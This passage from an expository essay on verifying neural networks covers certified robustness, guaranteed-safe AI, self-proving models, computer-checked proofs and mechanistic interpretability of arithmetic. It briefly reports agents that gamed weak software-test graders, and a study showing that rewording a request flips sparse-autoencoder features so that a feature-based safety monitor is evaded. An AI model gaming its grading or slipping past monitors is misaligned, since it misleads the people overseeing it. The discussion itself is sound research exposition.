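R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

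R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

Suppose the network's two answers meet at a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the original picture must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the boundary. Moving the picture 0.3 towards the boundary leaves 75% of the copies on the original side. Moving it the full 0.64 leaves half, so the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues' theorem means that no other shape of boundary can eliminate the majority over a shorter distance.

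In practice, p_A has to be estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius is still only 1.9. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the original network may change its answer within the radius.

Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was correct, with a certified radius of 0.5, on 49% of pictures. A change within that radius can shift one of a picture's 150,528 numbers by half the full range of brightness, but if the change is spread evenly over all of them, each can move by only about a third of a brightness step. Making the whole photograph one step brighter moves it a distance of 1.5, which is outside the radius.

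This limitation comes partly from the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise can certify only a ball around the picture, and describes other kinds of noise that certify differently shaped regions.

A certificate of this kind can be valid even when the answer is wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks that look for an altered picture surrounded by a large region in which every picture is certified to get the same wrong label.

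### Writing down what we want

Although "the label does not change within this radius" is a precise statement about numbers, "the network recognises pedestrians" is not, because nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. If we could, we would already have a program for recognising pedestrians and might not need the network.

Verifying a small region around each of 10,000 labelled test photographs doesn't fill the gap, because the next photograph from a car's camera will almost certainly fall outside all of those regions. We can estimate how often a new photograph would have a provably stable, correct answer, but this is an ordinary statistical estimate that assumes new photographs come from the same distribution as the test photographs.

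ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its inputs are already physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can define "far away" with a number. Cameras don't provide such inputs, so some of the competition's problems put a second network in front of the one under test. In one set, an image generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then tries to prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly from the picture.

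This turns a vague requirement about pictures into a precise one about five numbers. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces fog, or draws vehicles in a way that makes their distance unusually easy to estimate, the proof is weak evidence about a real road.

The sentence filter in the table has the same weakness. Its developers wanted it to give a sentence the same label when someone rewords it. They generated rewordings, had a language model convert each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The proof covers every point in the box, but a person's rewording may fall outside it. The proof also covers only the small filter, not the language model that produces the numbers.

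Within its stated set, a completed proof passes all three tests for a principled reason. It relies on the weights, it doesn't depend on similar successes elsewhere, and it defines exactly where the guarantee ends. But a proof made of thousands of separate cases may not explain to people how the network works in general, and it may cover too little of the task to explain the network's success.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

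In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance from small networks to whole AI systems. They note that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

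Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. For a drone, the world model would be the physics of flight, and the specification might be that the drone never enters a certain area. The proof would cover situations that no test flight had included. Dalrymple and colleagues think such systems could remain competitive with systems that have no guarantees.

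Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for a system that deals with people. A proof that a household robot won't injure anyone would need a model of what people do around robots, and any mistake in the model would carry over to the conclusion. Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to predict behaviour exactly if it allows for a wide enough range of possibilities. This reply is reasonable for the drone, because engineers can allow for stronger winds than they expect. But if the household robot's model allows people to do almost anything, the verifier may be unable to prove any useful action safe.

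The 2026 competition shows how far this has progressed for simple controllers. In one set of problems, the verifier has to prove that a system with two to six state variables, starting from any safe point, will never leave its safe region. These problems have all three parts of the proposal on a very small scale, but even there the world model can be imperfect. For the 275-parameter drone controller, the developers replaced the physics of flight with a small network trained to approximate it, so the proof would apply to a real drone only if the approximation was good enough.

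Recent mathematics shows that finding proofs has become much easier since 2024, which helps with the verifier. This progress does not help engineers determine whether their world model is accurate or whether the specification leaves out a kind of harm.

### Checking each answer

For some tasks, we can leave the model unexplained and check its answers. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2, and adds that

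47 × 46 − 9 × 240 = 2.

We can easily confirm that 2 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 240 and 46 also divides the left side, and therefore 2, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. This proves the answer is right, however the model found it.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, developed a general theory of such models. A self-proving model gives an answer and then responds to questions from a verifier, a fast program that people have written for the task. The verifier needs two properties:

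- **Completeness:** some prover can always convince it of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is wrong, no prover can convince it with a probability greater than s.

Soundness applies to every input and every prover, including a prover with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's design. The model is scored only on average, over inputs from some distribution. If it convinces the verifier on a fraction β of these inputs, it must answer correctly on at least a fraction β − s. But a user with a particular question doesn't have to rely on this average, because the verifier can check the model's answer to that question.

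Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers to a verifier. One training method had it imitate conversations that the verifier had accepted. The verifier accepted proofs from the version trained on the most detailed examples 96% of the time, according to Papernotes' summary of the work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. In the other 4% of cases, the user may get no usable answer but knows that the proof failed.

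Their other method rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts. Developers now widely use this approach to train language models on problems with checkable answers. It is safest when soundness holds, because a wrong answer then has only a small chance of earning a reward. A set of software tests is a much weaker verifier, as the agents that gamed their grading showed.

A verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers is still likely to accept one if a model makes enough attempts. Suppose the verifier accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 1%, and a model that can't solve a problem submits 100 wrong answers. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Repeating the check on each answer ten times with fresh random questions, and requiring it to pass every time, reduces the chance of accepting a given wrong answer from 1% to 10^(−20).

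### A computer-checked proof about fluids

Checking answers has achieved the most in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can produce unlimited speeds within a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

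Such checking used to take far too much work for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that converting one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work.

People could accept the theorem without knowing how the agents' networks worked or whether they were usually reliable. A human mathematician's proof would have had to pass the same check. The check does not show that the agents' next result is correct, so that result needs its own proof.

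We do need to trust the checker. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that these versions are unlikely to share a bug.

This mattered in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers used an exported copy that could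 not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. For example, if we specify only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. We also need to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

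For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community compared Alpöge's statement with the definition in its shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that he had not proved an easier statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Such a comparison isn't always possible. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of famous problems, lists two, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, as incomplete. A checker can't confirm a solution to either until someone finishes the formal statement.

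A valid formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the explanation people read is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression is 1 but the product is −1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted that proof although the original argument was wrong.

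Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. But they argue that mathematicians still have to check the written argument if they want to learn from it why the theorem is true.

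### Answers that no program can check

Amit and colleagues cite a classic theorem that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time. But the theorem applies only to problems with an exactly defined answer, and the prover may need more computing power than anyone has.

Much of what people ask of AI has no such definition. No program can confirm that a summary is fair, that a business plan is wise or that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Some technical guarantees do not cover whether an answer is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes "proofs of inference", which certify that an answer came from a particular model. A hospital could use one to check that nobody had substituted a cheaper model, but the diagnosis could still be wrong.

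A person can act as the verifier, but the guarantee then depends on how well that person checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that research on verifying a model's outputs mostly uses the checks for training or assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. A doctor who questions a model about a scan may miss an inconsistency or accept a persuasive but false explanation, and no theorem bounds how often this happens.

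Sometimes a model's answer can be checked later against what happens. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, and a company can find out whether its plan made money. These results add to the model's record, but they come after someone has had to decide whether to trust the answer. Until then, confidence in the answer has to come from what people know about the model.

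## Reading the learned algorithm from the weights

Another way to learn about a model is to work out what its weights compute, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do.

Researchers have studied modular addition more thoroughly than almost any other example. It works like ordinary addition, except that the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number P, called the modulus. Clocks add hours this way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. If P is 7, then 3 + 6 gives 2 instead of 9.

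### Memorising first, generalising much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of answers, such as all the sums or quotients modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. The transformers received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

In one run, a network trained on half the entries in a modular division table got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

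The delay was longer with less training data. On a table for combining permutations, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the entries, removing another 1% lengthened the delay by 40% to 50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks only memorised the training entries, even when they trained on up to 95% of the table.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and found ways to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. But modular addition is simple enough that researchers can find out what changes inside the network during grokking.

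### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it turns numbers into angles:

1. It places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(2πka/P), sin(2πka/P)). The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle.
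2. It combines the points for a and b using the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. For angles A and B, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Take P = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1. Each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9. That is the position of 2. The scores are:

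| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With P = 113, the steps are only 3.2 degrees. The right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or 0.998. In exact arithmetic this gap would be enough to pick out the right answer. But a network turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so to make the right answer 1,000 times as probable as the runner-up, it needs a difference of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With one frequency it would have to multiply the scores by about 4,500, and small errors in the weights could still change which answer scores highest.

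Changing k doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts some wrong answer one step away from the right one. With k = 14, for example, that answer differs from the right one by 8, since 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. Using several frequencies does help, because they put different wrong answers close to the right one. Nanda and colleagues' network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight all five equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which differs by 16, scores 2.6. Multiplying the scores by about 3 now gives the same odds of 1,000 to 1.

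McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that if a network's frequencies are random, the number it needs grows no faster than the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, a modulus ten times as large requires about three more frequencies if the right answer must outscore the others by a quarter of the maximum score.

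This explanation gives a principled reason for success on unseen pairs. Adding P to a number turns its angle through k full turns, back to the same point, so adding angles matches addition modulo P. For any a and b, the score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate. The argument doesn't depend on which pairs were in the training set or on results from other networks.

Reading the algorithm from the weights also shows where the network should stop working. The network has a point for each of 113 symbols but none for a 114th, and its frequencies are useless for another modulus. If training had left one number off its circle, the network might get sums containing that number wrong. Only 225 of the 12,769 pairs contain any given number, so a small random test might miss the fault.

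But this argument describes an idealized network. In the real network, cosine waves at the five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the scores. To prove that every answer is right, we would also need to limit how much the remaining 5% can affect the scores. This problem comes up in the accuracy proofs of the next section.

### What changed during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. At each stage, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the scores, and again with those five removed.

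For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers on the training pairs came to depend on them, although performance on held-out pairs stayed poor. The loss on held-out pairs then dropped suddenly, as training removed the memorised answers. The sudden improvement therefore followed thousands of passes of gradual change. But nobody could have used these measures to predict it, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track.

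The memorised answers disappeared because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, varied the weight decay for a two-layer network with random answers on 10% of its training pairs. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training pairs and got 0% on held-out pairs. With a little, it memorised the random answers but also generalised. With five times that amount, it generalised and forgot the random answers, and with ten times that amount, it failed to learn. Weight decay isn't always essential, however, since Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run.

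Wang and colleagues also explain why training finds circles at all. In an addition table, raising a by 1 moves every answer along by 1. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such a shift, and the mathematics of the first steps of training splits into a separate equation for each frequency. A hidden unit has weights for a, for b and for the output. If all three have the same strength s at some frequency, and their phases match, then

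ds/dt = Cs² − λs,

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The frequency grows if s is above λ/C and dies away if it is below. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, a frequency that starts at 0.2 grows and one that starts at 0.05 vanishes. Larger ones also grow faster, so the frequency that happens to start strongest usually takes over the unit. The equation holds only while the weights are small, but it starts from the training data and doesn't assume beforehand that waves will matter.

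In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same competition between frequencies and compared it to a lottery, because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. For this task, researchers can explain fairly completely both why the solution works and why training found it.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm became known as the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Transformers with ordinary attention seemed to use the clock. When the researchers held the attention fixed, with equal weight on both numbers, the network instead took the midpoint between the two points on the circle.

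The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between the two angles, or directly opposite, and doubling either direction gives the sum of the angles. But midpoints can fall anywhere inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza, and the closer one is to the centre, the weaker the signal. The score becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/P)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).

For P = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both equal 2 modulo 7. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle.

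Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on a − b in the second network's scores. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Using several circles helps because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

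Two later papers argue that the algorithms are more similar than they look. McCracken and colleagues compare both algorithms to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On their account, each frequency in a trained network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though without a sharp boundary, and the network outputs the candidate common to all the sets. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers.

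In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and looked at the units' total inputs before the ReLU. These totals formed a filled disc in both the pizza network and the supposed clock network. They concluded that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

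This is good evidence that both networks combine numbers in the same way at that step. But the networks still differ in their final scores, which Zhong and colleagues found to depend strongly on a − b in one network and only weakly in the other. Both descriptions can be right at different levels of detail. The general one is enough for judging whether the networks should get unseen pairs right, but identifying the pairs closest to failing requires the finer one.

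He and colleagues give an example of what the finer description can deliver. They studied an idealised network that squares its totals instead of applying ReLU, uses every frequency equally and spreads the phases of its units evenly. They proved that for two different numbers a and b, its scores are proportional to

- P/2 − 1 for the right answer,
- P/4 − 1 for 2a and for 2b (modulo P),
- −1 for everything else.

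For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets a score of 2.5, while 6 and 5 get 0.75 each. A network that meets the conditions exactly is right on every pair, and we know which wrong answers score highest. Trained networks meet the conditions only approximately.

### How to test a reading

In their work on the clock, Nanda and colleagues described 433 of their network's 512 hidden units with formulas that multiplied waves together, and each formula explained more than 85% of its unit's variation. McCracken and colleagues later found that simple sums of waves describe the first layer better. Even a description that closely matches the activity inside a network doesn't establish that the network uses what the description picks out, so researchers also intervene on the network.

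The simplest intervention is to remove a part. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything but the five frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions through which the units' activity feeds those frequencies, the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. This is strong evidence that the network depends on these frequencies and on little else.

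Removing parts of a larger model can give misleading results. Setting a unit to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often set it to its average value instead. Removing an important part may also have little effect if other parts do the same job.

A more informative test swaps part of a network's activity between inputs, as in the experiment on 30 networks that tracked whether the number of ones was even or odd. If the explanation is right about what information the swapped part carries, the output should change in a predictable way.

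Causal abstraction, a standard that Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2021, defines exactly what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires a proposed algorithm and a map from each quantity in the algorithm to a part of the network. Whenever we replace a quantity in the algorithm with its value from another input, and make the matching swap in the network, the algorithm and the network must give the same answer.

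Suppose we think that a certain part of a network holds the carry from the units column. The carry is 1 in 47 + 38 and 0 in 41 + 32. If we replace the first sum's carry with the second's, the carrying program outputs 75 instead of 85. If we are right about the network, it should also output 75 when we make the same replacement in that part. A prediction of a specific wrong answer is much less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that accuracy will drop.

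Even so, researchers can usually check only a sample of swaps, so the result has the same limits as any other test. For example, a sample of ordinary sums would rarely include a carry that runs through ten columns. But researchers can use a confirmed explanation to work out which unusual inputs to try next.

### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. Two studies of the same kinds of model reached conclusions that seem incompatible.

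Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama3-8B. They located the parts responsible for arithmetic by swapping activity between problems, then set everything else to its average value. To measure how much of the model's behaviour survived, they used

faithfulness = (score with the circuit alone − score with nothing) / (score of the whole model − score with nothing),

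where each score is the logit of the right answer as a fraction of the largest logit. The circuit reached 0.96. In the later layers it needed only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%.

Most of these units follow simple rules. In 226 − 68, for example, one unit responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls in some interval. Each rule adds a little to the logit of the right answer, 158, which ends up highest. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important units to such rules and call the collection a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by only 29 points on average, from about 95%, because other rules still favoured the right answer.

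Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an algorithm closer to the clock. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Each model represents a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and along a straight line that increases with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix.

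"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and then inserting activity for the right one. The real activity raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, and the matching point on the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. Principal component analysis with the same number of components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

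The sum 47 + 38 shows how the circles work together. The circle of period 100 points to 85, but 84 and 86 score 0.998 on it, a near tie like the one with a single frequency and P = 113. The circles with shorter periods rule out 84 and 86, because the answer must be odd and end in 5. The straight line separates 85 from 185.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and a unit that responds to a range of results could be using the straight line or the circle of period 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves play a part but think the full mechanism is more complicated. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic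 in language models as an open problem.

A model that used the helix perfectly would get every sum from 0 to 99 right, including those absent from its training text. GPT-J gets one in five wrong, so it can't be using the helix perfectly, and we can't predict from the helix alone which sums it will get wrong. But if we count the four circles equally, the correct answer 85 scores 4, while 95 scores 3.81 and 86 scores only 1.12, so wrong answers should be off by ten more often than by one.

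GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so its success with two-digit numbers is weak evidence that it will succeed with three-digit ones.

A bag of heuristics gives even less reason to expect success outside the tested range. Each rule covers some problems, and nothing guarantees that enough rules will favour the right answer on a new one. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. This difference is too small for us to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

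Both studies mostly examined the inside of models on problems they had already solved, which makes it easier to learn how the models succeed than where they fail. Both studies also used models that read each number in these problems as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time may work differently, and the small transformers that Quirke and colleagues studied did compute carries column by column.

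A circuit that a model uses for several tasks would justify broader confidence. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that 28 units in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer, help it add plain numbers, hours, months and weekdays. The model adds in base 10 even when the question is about a clock, whereas a network trained only on modular addition would use circles that match the modulus.

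For questions such as what time it will be in a given number of hours, these were the results:

| Units in layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All working normally | 86.3% |
| Only the 28 units working | 78.8% |
| The 28 units set to zero | 48.4% |
| The 28 units with their signs reversed | 16.7% |

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a circuit gives us reason to trust the model on unseen sums in all these forms, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer. But other parts of the model contribute too, since it still got almost half of the questions right with the 28 units set to zero. An unfamiliar wording might not activate the circuit at all, so we would need a separate explanation of when the model uses it.

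### Reading a stand-in for the model

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers know which algorithms to look for. For most of what language models do, they have no list of candidates, so they often train a second network to stand in for part of the model and examine that instead. One kind is the sparse autoencoder, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used to break a model's activity into features. Another is the transcoder, which learns to reproduce one layer's output from its input. Researchers label each feature by the text that activates it.

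These labels help to explain the model only if the stand-in is faithful. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested this in five families of language models by rewording sentences. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a culture concerned pathogens, but after a small change of wording they concerned workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on these features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

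Ladner and Althoff searched for rewordings that reduced the overlap between a model's 20 most active features before and after the change. They scored overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the average score across layers ranged from 0.37 (about 11 shared features) for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder to 0.79 (about 18) for its transcoder. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.54.

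A search can find bad cases but can't rule out worse ones, so they also adapted methods from formal verification. They enclosed the internal activity produced by many rewordings in one continuous region and calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the model anywhere in that region. Training GPT-2's sparse autoencoder to lower this limit reduced it by about 90%. But of the top 20 features, there were only two or three that they could prove would stay in the list.

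The other 17 or 18 do not necessarily change. The true number lies between what the verifier can prove and what the search could disrupt. The region also contains points that no actual sentence produces, which makes the proof harder.

Some of the changes come from GPT-2 itself rather than the stand-in. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-word replacements. A faithful account of the model should change when the model's computation changes, so perfectly stable features would have been misleading in those cases. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of provably stable features partly to GPT-2. Their results are still a serious problem for a monitor that relies on feature labels, because the features can change when the meaning of the request doesn't, whether the instability comes from the model or the stand-in.

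Researchers turned to stand-ins because they believed that single units in language models respond to unrelated things, as Ladner and Althoff also assume. The arithmetic results don't settle whether this is true. Nikankin and colleagues found simple rules for most of the important units, but they studied those units only on arithmetic problems, and the same units may respond to unrelated things in other text.

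If single units were readable on all kinds of text, researchers could read the model itself without having to show that a stand-in matches it. They would still have to explain how the units work together. Nikankin and colleagues identified what 91% of the important arithmetic units in Llama3-8B respond to, but could not predict which sums the model would get wrong.

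## Turning an explanation into a proof or an estimate of accuracy

The clock explanation accounts for 95% of the variation in a modular addition network's scores, but we can't tell from it whether the other 5% ever changes an answer. We could find out by running the network on all 12,769 input pairs, but then the explanation would contribute nothing. If we understand why a network succeeds, we should be able to establish its accuracy with less work than trying every input.

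In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations. They turned an explanation of some small transformers into proofs of accuracy, then measured each proof's length and how much of the true accuracy it guaranteed.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no ReLU units and 8,320 parameters. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

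They had all learned the same method:

1. **Attend more to larger numbers.** A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.
2. **Copy whatever gets attention.** Full attention to a number puts its logit about 21.7 above those of other numbers, on average.

Given 50, 49, 20 and 3, a typical transformer puts about 77% of its attention on the 50 and 23% on the 49. The logit for 50 then leads by about (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or 12, which is a safe margin. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it puts 47% on the three 49s together, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5. A connection that bypasses the attention head also contributes to the logits, typically by around 2.5, so it could put 49 ahead of 50 on such an input.

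Each proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that calculates a number from a transformer's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every transformer of this design, this number is no higher than the true accuracy:

C(weights) ≤ true accuracy.

The argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation can't lead to a false guarantee. If a transformer doesn't work as the researchers think, the program returns a low number. Nearly all the length of a proof comes from running the program, so Gross and colleagues measured length in arithmetic operations.

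Researchers who test an explanation by experiment often set the unexplained parts of a network to their average values. In a proof, we have to assume that those parts reduce accuracy as much as they could. If all we know about the bypass is that it can change each logit by up to 2.5, we have to count logits of 50, 49, 49 and 49 as a failure, even if the transformer gives the right answer.

The simplest proof is to run the transformer on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of how the model works, but it takes about 2^47 (141 trillion) operations.

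A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose we take the input 10, 30, 50, 20, keep the 50 and the final 20, and fill the other places with numbers from the list, using at most one number besides 50 and 20. If the transformer is right on every input we can make this way, it must also be right on the original. So the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the least favourable order each time, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because the transformers make almost no use of the order.

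This leaves at most about a million cases (64³ × 4), and the program can look up most of each calculation in tables prepared beforehand. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, 4 million times fewer than trying every input, and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

An even shorter proof can't go through every combination of three numbers, so it relies more on the explanation. For example, numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the program can treat them all alike and assume the worst about what happens when the transformer copies them.

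Taking the worst case for each part of a score separately loses track of how the parts vary together, just as interval propagation did with two units that cancelled out. Gross and colleagues reduced the loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into another before taking the worst cases. This correction doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same number of operations:

| What the program goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
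|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Combinations of up to three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers, with the correction | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two numbers, without the correction | 2^21 | 34.9% |

A test on 18,400 random inputs would measure the transformers' accuracy to within a percentage point, so the proofs are more useful for measuring how good the explanation is. "Attend to larger numbers and copy them" is less complete than it sounds, because the shortest proofs that used it could guarantee only about 70 of the 99.9 points of accuracy. The guarantees tended to be better for transformers whose attention followed this simple pattern more closely, though the relationship was loose.

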